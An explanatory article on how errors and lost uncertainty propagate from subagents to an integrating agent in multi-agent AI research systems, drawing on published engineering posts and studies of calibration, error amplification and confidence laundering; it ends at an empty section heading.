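# Error propagation in AI research pipelines with one integrating agent

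## Subagents, handoffs and the integrating agent

Some AI research systems divide a question among several AI agents, called subagents, and have another agent, the integrator, combine their reports into an answer. Engineers also call the integrator the orchestrator or lead agent. Each agent is a large language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a web search, reading the result and choosing its next step, until it has something to report. An error propagates when a mistake made along the way, such as trusting an unreliable web page or omitting a doubt from a summary, affects the final answer.

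The integrator usually does little of the research itself. It works from other agents' summaries, and most of the ways these systems fail are related to this.

### From question to answer

The integrator splits the user's question into parts, then writes an instruction and starts a subagent for each part. The instruction contains nearly all the information the subagent gets about the question. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a subagent starts with a fresh context (the text a model can take into account at one time) and receives neither the integrator's conversation with the user nor the results of the integrator's searches.

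The subagents then work in parallel. Each one runs queries, opens pages, follows some leads and drops others, and condenses this work into a report. It then passes the report to the integrator, which is the handoff. The integrator does not receive the subagent's searches or their results, since "only its final message returns to the parent", according to the documentation. The integrator compares the reports, may send out more subagents to fill gaps, and writes the answer.

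### Why engineers split the work

Much of the reason is limited context. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in mid-2025 Anthropic's research system had a limit of 200,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had long been sceptical of multi-agent systems, saw managing this limit as the design's key benefit in his weblog post *Anthropic*. Each subtask has its own context, so the whole system can process far more text than any one agent.

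A larger context window would help less than expected, because models recall information less accurately as their context fills up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot". One cause is that transformers, the neural networks behind these models, relate every token to every other, so ten times the text means a hundred times as many pairs. Another is that models have seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual, but it gives engineers a reason to keep the integrator's context small. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it uses 30,000 and returns 1,500, the integrator gets a twentieth of the text. Because the design is meant to compress the subagent's work, engineers can't simply remove the loss of detail that results.

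*The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the opposite mistake. During a session with three subagents, a casual request to check on them pulled one subagent's whole raw transcript into the main conversation, adding tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output.

The other big attraction is that several subagents can follow separate lines of a question at once and cover more ground than one agent could within its limits. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* names thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit, and adds that such systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation. The guide is fairly discouraging about using multi-agent systems by default. Anthropic had seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, only to find that better instructions to a single agent did equally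 well.

### Anthropic's research system of 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 13, 2025) describes in detail a system of this kind, the one behind Claude's Research feature. The integrating agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system would cut off part of its context if it exceeded 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at once. After reading their findings, it decides whether to continue, and if so it can create more subagents or change its strategy. Once it has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong, and the user receives the cited report.

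Early on, the integrator divided the work poorly because its instructions to subagents were too short. Told to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the integrator give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules to the prompts for matching effort to the task: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

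On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the integrating agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the work among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

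The 90.2% gain is relative and comes from models that Anthropic has since replaced. If the single agent had scored 40 points out of 100, the gain would mean a score of about 76, but Anthropic gave no absolute scores. A larger problem is that the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. By Anthropic's count, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. Without a comparison at equal token budgets, the 90.2% gain is good evidence that more searching finds more, but weak evidence that the integrating agent combines reports well.

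### Such systems in late 2026

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) still recommends one integrator with subagents as the starting point for most uses, after comparing five ways to organise agents, including a shared store that all agents read and write with no integrator. *Building multi-agent systems* gives the estimate of token use in a different form, as 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent on an equivalent task, which is consistent with the older figures.

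The deep-research workflow in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) runs web searches in parallel, fetches the sources and has agents challenge the claims before it writes a cited report. The workflow is partly meant to counter what Anthropic calls self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own findings when judging them. A separate agent with a fresh context should avoid at least some of that bias.

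The other is size. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs with tens to hundreds of parallel subagents, in which some agents try to refute what others found and the run repeats until the answers converge. A hundred reports of 2,000 tokens each would have filled the 2025 integrator's context, so at this scale the reports have to be summarised again or filtered. DeepSeek has proposed a similar design, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026), in which a Router assigns tasks and talks to the user, and Workers carry out the tasks independently and report back. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) presents a joint project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research on data from millions of brain cells. The project used 1,946 agents, according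 to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), and their leads still need laboratory tests.

### What the integrator cannot see

A subagent's report normally includes its conclusion and some of the grounds for it, but rarely the searches that found nothing, the pages the subagent opened and rejected, or the point at which it settled on one reading of an ambiguous document. An integrator cannot tell from the sentence "tests found no contamination" whether the subagent read the laboratory's results or a headline about them.

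Information can be lost a second time when the integrator writes to the user. In Anthropic's developer tools, the integrator receives the subagent's final message word for word, but it may summarise that message again in its reply.

Information also does not pass easily between subagents. In the 2025 system, the integrator could not steer subagents while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another. If one found that a much-quoted source was unreliable, the others would keep using it unless the integrator saw the connection and sent out a new round. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* calls the integrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and warns that critical details often get lost after several handoffs. This observation comes from engineering practice and is not backed by measured error rates.

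Some of the subagents' work is hidden from the integrating agent only by default. Anthropic's tools keep each subagent's full transcript for 30 days unless the developer changes that period, and a developer can resume a finished subagent and ask it another question. The 2025 post also recommends that subagents save certain results to files and pass on only a reference, to avoid what it calls a "game of telephone". The work behind a report is therefore often still available, but someone has to build the system so that the integrating agent checks it.

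### All-source analysis, the human counterpart

Intelligence services have organised work this way for decades. In all-source analysis, an analyst combines reports from different kinds of collection, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and human informants, into one assessment. The analyst typically reads what the collectors have written up, and may never learn who an informant is or how the informant got the information. This role is similar to the integrating agent's, and research on it is older and richer than research on AI agents, partly because of failures such as the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons. An important difference is that collectors of different kinds use different instruments, whereas five subagents may be copies of the same model with the same search tool.

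### The factory leak

An invented case makes the problems easier to follow. Several people in a town have fallen ill, a factory nearby has had a chemical leak, and a user asks whether the leak caused the illness. The integrator sends out five subagents, which report as follows:

- A says yes. It relies on a press release.
- B says yes. It relies on a newspaper article that repeats the press release.
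- C says yes. It relies on a news website that repeats the press release too.
- D says no, on the strength of tests of the local water.
- E has no firm answer. It reports a weak hint of a link and words it as no more than that.

D's report is a dissent, a judgment that contradicts what most of the other subagents concluded. The water tests are a minority finding, a fact that only one or a few subagents have found. A subagent may report a minority finding without disagreeing with anyone, or may dissent based on facts that all the subagents have.

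An integrator that counts verdicts finds three in favour, one against and one undecided, and might write that the leak probably caused the illness. A careful reader of all the underlying material would see that the case for this rests on one press release and the case against it on one set of measurements. That reader would not necessarily side with D, since the samples could have come from the wrong wells or been taken a week after the chemical had washed away, or people could have breathed it in. But the reader would consider the question open, and the user would know what to check next.

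### Calibration, independence and provenance

An integrator is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its claims turn out to be true. If it assigns 80% to each of a hundred different claims, it is well calibrated at that level if about eighty are true, and overconfident if only sixty are. One answer about one factory cannot show whether it is calibrated, because calibration is measured over many answers. A calibrated agent can also be uninformative. If 30% of suspected clusters of this kind have an industrial cause, an agent that answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless for telling one town from another.

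Developers do not necessarily measure whether the confidence in a claim matches a track record. The model that graded outputs for Anthropic's 2025 system scored factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. These criteria cover whether claims match their sources, but none of them covers confidence.

Independence concerns the errors in different reports. Two reports are independent if, given the true answer, a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. In symbols, with H for "the leak caused the illness" and r₁ and r₂ for the two reports,

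P(r₁ and r₂ | H) = P(r₁ | H) × P(r₂ | H),

and the same holds if H is false. Only then may an integrator multiply the weight of one report by the weight of the next. Say the odds are even at the start, and a "yes" is three times as likely if the leak is to blame as if it is not. Three independent "yes" reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. If A, B and C merely pass on the press release, they are together worth as much as the press release, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Counting it three times is double counting.

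Separate contexts keep subagent B from copying subagent A's report, but they don't stop both from finding the same page or from sharing habits that come from running on the same model. Human testers of Anthropic's system noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (websites written to rank high in search results) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. A preference like that affects all subagents at once. Mistakes that agents tend to make together are called correlated errors.

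Provenance is the record of which source and which step a claim came from. It would let the integrator discover that A, B and C share one source. An ordinary citation may not reveal this. B's citation would pass a check, because it would point to the newspaper article and the article does report that the leak caused the illness. The common origin becomes visible only if someone records where the newspaper got its story. The integrator also needs that record in time to use it. In Anthropic's published workflow of 2025, the citation agent started after the research loop had ended, too late for anything it found to change how the integrator had weighed the reports.

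## How errors spread, grow or get caught

A wrong claim can reach the final answer in three ways, all possible in the factory leak. A subagent may make a mistake and pass it on, as D would if it misread a unit in the water tests. Several subagents may receive the same error, either from a shared source, such as the press release behind A, B and C, or from an instruction in which the integrator names the wrong chemical. Or the integrator may read five sound reports and still get the answer wrong, for instance by reporting E's weak hint as an established link.

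Where an error enters the pipeline largely determines what could catch it. If subagent D misreads a unit, another report may contradict D's, and the integrator can look into the conflict. If the instruction names the wrong chemical, comparing reports won't reveal the error, because all five subagents looked for the same wrong chemical. The integrator's own mistakes come after all the reports, so only a later check can catch them.

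Errors can also shrink or grow as they pass between agents. An agent that receives a doubtful claim may drop it, repeat it, or draw further conclusions from it. If it draws further conclusions, the answer contains more false statements than the original report did.

### A simple model

Suppose the integrator splits a question into n parts, each subagent gets its part wrong with probability p, and one wrong part is enough to spoil the answer. A subagent is right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n subagents are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the answer fails with probability

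1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If eight subagents each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, and any single error flaws the final answer, then the answer will be flawed about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

Now let the integrator catch and correct a share d of the errors. An error then survives only if a subagent makes it and the integrator misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). The answer fails with probability

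1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If the integrator catches three quarters of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors per subagent drops from 5% to 1.25%, and the chance of failure drops from about 34% to about 10%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives the same two expressions and gives a coding example in which three agents each err 10% of the time. The system fails 27.1% of the time, and a reviewer that catches half of the agents' errors lowers this to 14.3%.

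For small error rates, the result is close to n × p × (1 − d). Raising the share of errors caught (d) from 50% to 75% therefore lowers it about as much as halving every subagent's error rate (p), which may be harder.

The formula is good for seeing which quantities matter and poor for predicting how often a real system fails, because most of its assumptions are false in practice:

- One error doesn't always spoil the answer. It does if the task is to list every board member of a set of companies. In the factory leak, five subagents study the same question, and the answer can survive a bad report.
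- Errors aren't independent. In the extreme case all eight subagents make the same mistake at the same time, 5% of the time, and failure without any checking is 5%, much better than 34%. But the integrator then has no disagreement to notice, so d may be close to zero.
- The share caught isn't the same for all errors. An integrator can spot a contradiction between two reports fairly easily. If it has divided the question into parts that don't overlap, no two reports cover the same fact and there is nothing to contradict. Engineers who divide the work to cover more ground make d smaller at the same time as they make n larger.
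- Noticing an error is not the same as correcting it. The integrator may see that two reports conflict and have no means of telling which is right.
- The integrator makes mistakes too. If it adds an error of its own to 5% of answers, failure in the example rises from about 10% to about 14%. It may also throw out correct findings, such as D's water tests, because they look like errors.

### Gains and losses at equal budgets

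*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, giving both the same tools, prompts and total budget of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's 90.2% gain lacked such a comparison. A revised version of the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The revised study covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the task sets), six task sets and five architectures.

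One architecture is a single agent. In the "centralized" architecture, an integrator directs subagents over several rounds and cross-checks their work. In the "independent" architecture, subagents work alone and a final step combines their outputs. In the other two, agents debate one another, either without an integrator ("decentralized") or with one ("hybrid"). The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change for the centralized and independent teams.

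| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on web pages) | 32% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57% | −50% | −70% |

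The average change over all tasks and team architectures was −0.3%, but this average obscures the differences between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because subagents can separately read company filings, follow the news and look at operations without needing each other's results. Crafting an object in Minecraft doesn't divide at all, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one subagent and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another, and used up its budget on messages.

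The web-browsing result matters most for research systems. Teams whose reports nobody compared did a third worse than a single agent, while teams with an integrator did about as well as a single agent. The integrator's checking evidently removed most of the harm from splitting the task. Teams whose agents debated each other did a little better, at 9.2% above a single agent.

This result may not apply directly to research systems, because the budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, while one subagent in a research system may use tens of thousands. A single agent using 4,800 tokens is far from its context limit, so the main advantage of splitting the work, avoiding that limit, barely applies. The study is better evidence of how coordination affects errors than of whether a large research task needs several agents.

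Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust result, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate survives their strictest test, but the claim concerns how that rate interacts with the number of agents, and the coefficient for that interaction does not survive. Still, the 45% rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

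They also classified the errors, which gives some idea of what an integrator catches. Failures to use information the team already had occurred in 16% to 25% of baseline cases and in 8.3% with a centralized team. Contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9.1%. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 21–24% to 18.3%. This roughly fits the simple model if d depends on the kind of error, because an integrator with all the reports can see that one ignores a fact in another, but has no similar way to spot a rounding error.

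### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People often quote two other figures from this study, an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. They commonly take these to mean that a team without an integrator makes 17.2 times as many errors as a single agent, and that an integrator reduces this to 4.4 times. Banu, for example, treats the figures as ratios of error rates, though he warns against using them in his formula.

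The 17.2 and 4.4 figures can't be ratios of task failure rates. Single agents in the study failed on about 53% of tasks on average, and multiplying that by 4.4 gives more than 200%, and by 17.2 more than 900%.

In the revised text, Kim and colleagues define the two figures as trace-level factors, which estimate from the tokens in a run's record how much extra work coordination failures between agents caused. They report the ratio of task failures separately, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give similar or smaller ratios. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent teams on 37.0% and centralized teams on 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents (63.0/53.4), and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents (53.7/53.4 = 1.01).

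The misreading is understandable, because the same text says the 17.2 is what happens when "individual mistakes cascade to the final output". But the factor had no significant effect of its own on success in their regression (p = 0.66). They also measured it only once per architecture and used that value for all six task sets, so it can't show whether errors spread further in some kinds of work than in others.

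The independent teams are also an odd baseline, because their last step only concatenated the subagents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore reflects the difference between having an integrator and having none. It doesn't show how much a careful integrator improves on a careless one.

### What checking costs

An integrator that checks more thoroughly takes longer, and extra subagents can't make up for it. Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on s agents, the speedup is at most

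1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If the integrator's reading, checking and writing make up 10% of the work, eight subagents can make the whole task at most 4.7 times as fast. If that share is 20%, the limit is 3.3 times.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the law on teams of one to five copies of a model. Each team had twenty programming subtasks. Teams gained the most speed when eighteen subtasks were independent and practically none when sixteen depended on one another. Even with eighteen independent subtasks, the speedup stayed below the limit for two of the three models.

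The paper also takes predictions about centralized teams from the theory of distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work on one job by exchanging messages. A central agent should reduce the number of messages and prevent conflicting edits, since only one agent at a time changes the shared work, but one slow agent can hold up the whole team. Teams that had to coordinate themselves did run into conflicts and communication overhead. A research system has fewer conflicting edits because its subagents mostly read, but it still has slow agents. The integrator must either wait for the slowest subagent or go ahead without its report and lose whatever was in it.

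### One faulty input or four

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduce REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a model that measures how large an error is at each step and how much of it each agent passes on, whereas the simple model treats an error as present or absent.

Every question is run twice, once unchanged and once with an error inserted. Another language model, the observer, scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input differs between the two runs, and does the same for its output. An agent's response is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. A response below 1 means the agent dampens the error, and a response above 1 means it amplifies it.

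A made-up system with four subagents and a single kind of error shows how the parts combine. Let each subagent have a response of 0.8, let each report have a weight of 0.25 in what the integrator reads, and let the integrator have a response of 0.9. If an error of size 1 enters one subagent's input:

- its report is off by 0.8;
- the integrator's input is off by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2;
- the answer is off by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

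If the same error enters all four subagents' inputs, the integrator's input is off by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the answer by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No agent has become any worse, and the error in the answer is four times as large. (These numbers are sizes of a change in content. An answer that is off by 0.72 does not have a 72% chance of being wrong.)

The full model tracks four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task. It replaces each single number with a matrix so that it can represent one kind of error leading to another, such as a factual error in the input leading to a hallucination in the output. Yu and colleagues estimate the matrices for each agent from one set of questions, then chain them to predict how errors affect the final answers to new questions.

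REPA was tested with three Qwen models in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. It was good at predicting which conditions would be most sensitive to errors. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results (0.83 to 0.85 across the models), compared with 0.47 for a regression straight from the inserted error to the final answer, which ignores the steps between. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25.

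The design may have inflated the correlation, because the observer that scored these runs had information about which error the experimenters had inserted, although it was instructed not to use this as evidence.

The accuracy results don't depend on those scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, a factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. The same kind of error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The effect of shared errors also varied a lot between workflows. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, where the agents are densely connected, and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. The largest model had the best accuracy on clean inputs in every workflow but still lost 21 to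 33 points to shared errors.

REPA gives each report a fixed weight, even when other reports contradict it. A good integrator would give little weight to a single wrong report that the others contradict, but it would have no reason to doubt four wrong reports that agree with each other. So the 4-to-1 ratio in the example probably understates the effect of shared errors relative to isolated ones when the integrator compares reports properly.

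The model seems useful for finding the agent at fault. When the experimenters disabled agents, accuracy was 17%, compared with 32% with no agents disabled. Repairing one agent selected by REPA raised it to 31%. Repairing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, since that agent may only have been repeating another agent's error.

### Errors that circulate

Both models so far let an error travel in one direction, from the subagents to the answer. Many systems run several rounds, and then an error can come back. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with equations similar to those for an epidemic. They follow one false claim. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently asserts the claim or relies on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim gives it up with probability δ. An agent that hasn't may pick it up from any agent whose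 messages it reads, with probability β for each one that has adopted it. The next value of sᵢ is then

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product runs over the agents j that send messages to agent i. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them passes the claim on. It has the same form as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with adoption in place of failure.

A claim that starts small will grow if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which is larger when messages can circulate more easily. If reports only flow from the subagents to the integrator, there are no loops and ρ is zero, so an error can reach the answer but can't keep spreading. If an integrator and four subagents exchange messages both ways, ρ is 2.

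Xie and colleagues fitted the equations to runs in which they had planted a false claim. For centralized systems, they found β = 0.67 and δ = 0, so agents in the fitted model never gave up the claim. By the end, all agents had adopted it. In decentralized systems, the claim passed less easily between any two agents (β = 0.37) and agents occasionally recovered (δ = 0.025), but 98% still ended up with it. With the centralized values and ρ = 2, a rare false claim would at first become about 2.3 times as common each round.

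This evidence covers what happens to a false claim once it is in circulation, but not how often false claims get in. In research systems, the main concern is the second round of subagents. An integrator that accepts one subagent's mistake may include it as background in the next set of instructions. The mistake then becomes a shared-input error, which was the far more damaging kind in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

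### Which agent is at fault

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of four systems by hand and attributed each failure to the integrator or to a subagent. The systems did online research, coding, web browsing and question answering from retrieved documents, with GPT-4o as the integrator. Subagents accounted for 32.4% of failures and the integrator for nearly all the rest. The integrator's share was highest in the document system (79%), where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports.

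Not all of the two thirds of failures attributed to the integrator came from combining reports badly. Zhu and colleagues counted errors of planning and routing as the integrator's and errors of tool use as the executors', so the integrator's share includes calling the wrong subagent and going round in circles as well as misjudging the evidence. Some of the integrator's failures began with a subagent's error, which the integrator noticed and changed the plan to get around. This made its own task harder, and if it then lost track, the failure counted as the integrator's. Zhu and colleagues say this partly explains the high share.

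Another experiment replaced the subagents' outputs with correct evidence. The integrator's uncertainty about which subagent to call next then fluctuated far less, with the fitted size of the swings falling from 3.16 to 0.49. So a good part of the integrator's apparent confusion is a reaction to bad reports.

An integrator's own reasoning may also cause errors. As an integrator, GPT-5 completed 25.1% of steps correctly when it reasoned at length and 30.2% when it reasoned briefly, using about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think the model's long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the reports. That is plausible, though the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations.

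A finer classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. A failure's group doesn't determine which agent caused it. For instance, the integrator may specify a task badly, causing an error that appears in every subagent's report. Kim and colleagues, who build on MAST, found coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over tasks, in 1.8% of cases with centralized teams and 12.4% with hybrid teams, where subagents also communicate with one another.

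An engineer choosing where to use a single strong model needs to compare how well the system performs with it in each role, rather than how often each agent is blamed for failures. Kim and colleagues tried strong and weak models in each role on the web-browsing tasks. In all three model families, centralized teams with strong subagents and a weak integrator did better than teams with the roles reversed. This result seems to conflict with the idea that the integrator is the bottleneck, and it comes from changing the system, whereas Zhu and colleagues' figures come from judgments about which agent failed. However, it covers only one set of tasks, in which most of the work is finding information, and an integrator can't put into the answer a fact that no subagent found.

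## Uncertainty lost when a report is handed over

A subagent can find a relevant fact and still mislead the integrator by leaving out how unsure it was. Suppose a subagent finds the factory leak slightly more likely than a virus to have caused the illness. If its report has to name one cause, it writes "the leak caused the illness". A subagent with laboratory results that leave hardly any doubt would write the same sentence, so the integrator can't tell a near-tie from a firm conclusion.

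The near-tie may turn out to be right even if its uncertainty is lost, but the integrator can't identify which claims are shaky and so has no particular reason to check them. Subagent E avoids this by calling its finding a weak hint. That uncertainty would still be lost if the integrator had asked for a yes-or-no verdict, or if it shortened "a weak hint of a link" to "a link" in its notes.

### Uncertainty absorption

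James March and Herbert Simon described the problem in human organisations in *Organizations* (1958). They called it uncertainty absorption, which occurs when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence.

March and Simon pointed out that whoever draws an inference from evidence has a good deal of influence over the decision when only the inference is passed on. For example, a sales office might interview two hundred customers and send headquarters only a forecast of 10,000 sales. Without the interviews, headquarters can't rework the forecast and can only decide how far to trust the sales office.

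Organisations have to rely on summarised reports because nobody at headquarters has time to read every interview. An integrating agent that receives a twentieth of the text has to rely on them too. More uncertainty is lost when there are several levels and each treats the inference from the level below as evidence. Intelligence analysts call this layering, and it contributed to the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

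### Confidence laundering

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, restate the idea for AI agents. Theirs is a position paper, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before an agent commits itself, it has some support for each of several options.
2. The next component needs one usable item, such as a search query, a filled-in field or an answer, so the agent selects one.
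3. Very different spreads of support can lead to the same selection.
4. A component that sees only the selected item can't tell those spreads apart.
5. A well-formed item looks reliable. A fluent answer seems reasoned and a filled-in field seems checked, so the receiver trusts the item more than the sender had reason to.

This loss of uncertainty has been called confidence laundering. In one example, an agent chooses among three search queries. Its support for them is 95%, 3% and 2% in one case and 36%, 34% and 30% in the other, but it sends the same query both times. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the support is, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The receiver gets only the selected query, without the spread of support behind it.

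In symbols, let π₁ and π₂ be the two spreads, Φ the rule that selects an item, and g any estimate of risk that the receiver computes from the item alone. Then

if Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), then g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)).

The receiver gives the near-tie and the firm choice the same risk, however clever g is.

A search query has no room to express doubt, so any uncertainty behind it is almost certainly lost. A subagent's report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is long enough to include the uncertainty, but whether it does depends on what the subagent writes and what the integrator asked for.

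An integrator that can't tell shaky claims from firm ones may still be well calibrated, so the claim that it becomes overconfident needs separate evidence. If half the unqualified statements it receives come from subagents that are 95% sure and half from subagents that are 55% sure, and both figures are accurate, an integrator that has learned this from experience would assign every statement a 75% probability, and about 75% of them would be true.

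An integrator that can't tell which statements are doubtful would do worse than one that can. Suppose a report contains ten statements, five doubtful and five more reliable, with 2.5 expected errors, 2.25 of them in the doubtful five. An integrator with time to check five statements will find an average of 1.25 errors if it picks them at random and 2.25 if it checks the doubtful ones.

Shi and colleagues compared the overconfidence of several models with and without a signal of upstream uncertainty. Every model was less overconfident with the signal. This supports the last step of the argument, at least for models that had not been taught to discount unhedged statements.

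### Whether the integrator can judge for itself

One could object that a subagent needs to state its findings and sources but not its confidence, because the integrator is a capable model and can read a report critically. The integrator may notice that a claim rests on one anonymous post, that the figures are inconsistent, or that another report contradicts the claim.

Shi and colleagues accept that such re-estimation is useful and often necessary. But they reply that the integrator can then infer doubt only from signs in the report, and that some doubts leave no sign there.

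Suppose E's hint comes from a health worker's remark that several patients live near the factory. If E quotes the remark and names its source, the integrator can see how little it proves. But suppose E was also unsure whether the health worker meant this outbreak or one the year before, and went with the likelier reading. If E reports only that "a health worker noted that several patients live near the factory", the integrator can't detect that doubt, however carefully it reads the report.

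The formal argument covers only estimates made from the selected item alone, but an integrator often has more information. It can compare reports, question E again or open E's transcript if the developer has allowed for this.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge finished work. Agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and other agents running on the same model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. These reviewers could read the solution and the surrounding code but couldn't run anything.

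One measure of such estimates is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The reviewers scored 0.58 with GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 with Gemini 3 Pro, so they could barely tell successes from failures. Agents that estimated the probability of success before seeing any solution scored slightly higher (0.62, 0.64 and 0.53), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

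In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was that the programmer would need to know the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. Nothing in the finished code indicated this risk. A reviewer found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the solution failed.

These reviewers had more information than an integrator usually has, because they could inspect the work itself. But programming isn't research, all three models now have successors, and an integrator may be a stronger model than its subagents. The 0.55 figure may therefore not hold in other settings, but the results make it risky to rely on critical reading alone.

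### Agents' confidence in their own work

The integrator could instead ask each subagent how sure it is, but subagents tend to be far too confident. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewers' average estimate of the chance of success was 73% with GPT-5.2-Codex (the actual success rate was 35%), 77% with Gemini 3 Pro (actual 22%) and 61% with Claude Opus 4.5 (actual 27%). High estimates for failed tasks were also much more common than low estimates for successful ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

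A fresh agent made each estimate, so the estimates reflect a model's confidence in work by another copy of itself. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, describe similar trouble with AI analysis agents in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent missed a large amount of data when making a draft figure, and the investigators judged that human researchers with enough time would have produced "substantially more calibrated" write-ups.

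When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the reviewers were no better at telling them apart.

A developer with a record of past results can get the same effect by fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. This reduced the gap to about 1 point for GPT-5.2-Codex. But if the original estimates barely distinguish success from failure, most of the corrected ones will be close to 35%, which makes them calibrated but uninformative.

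### Numbers, words, alternatives and internal states

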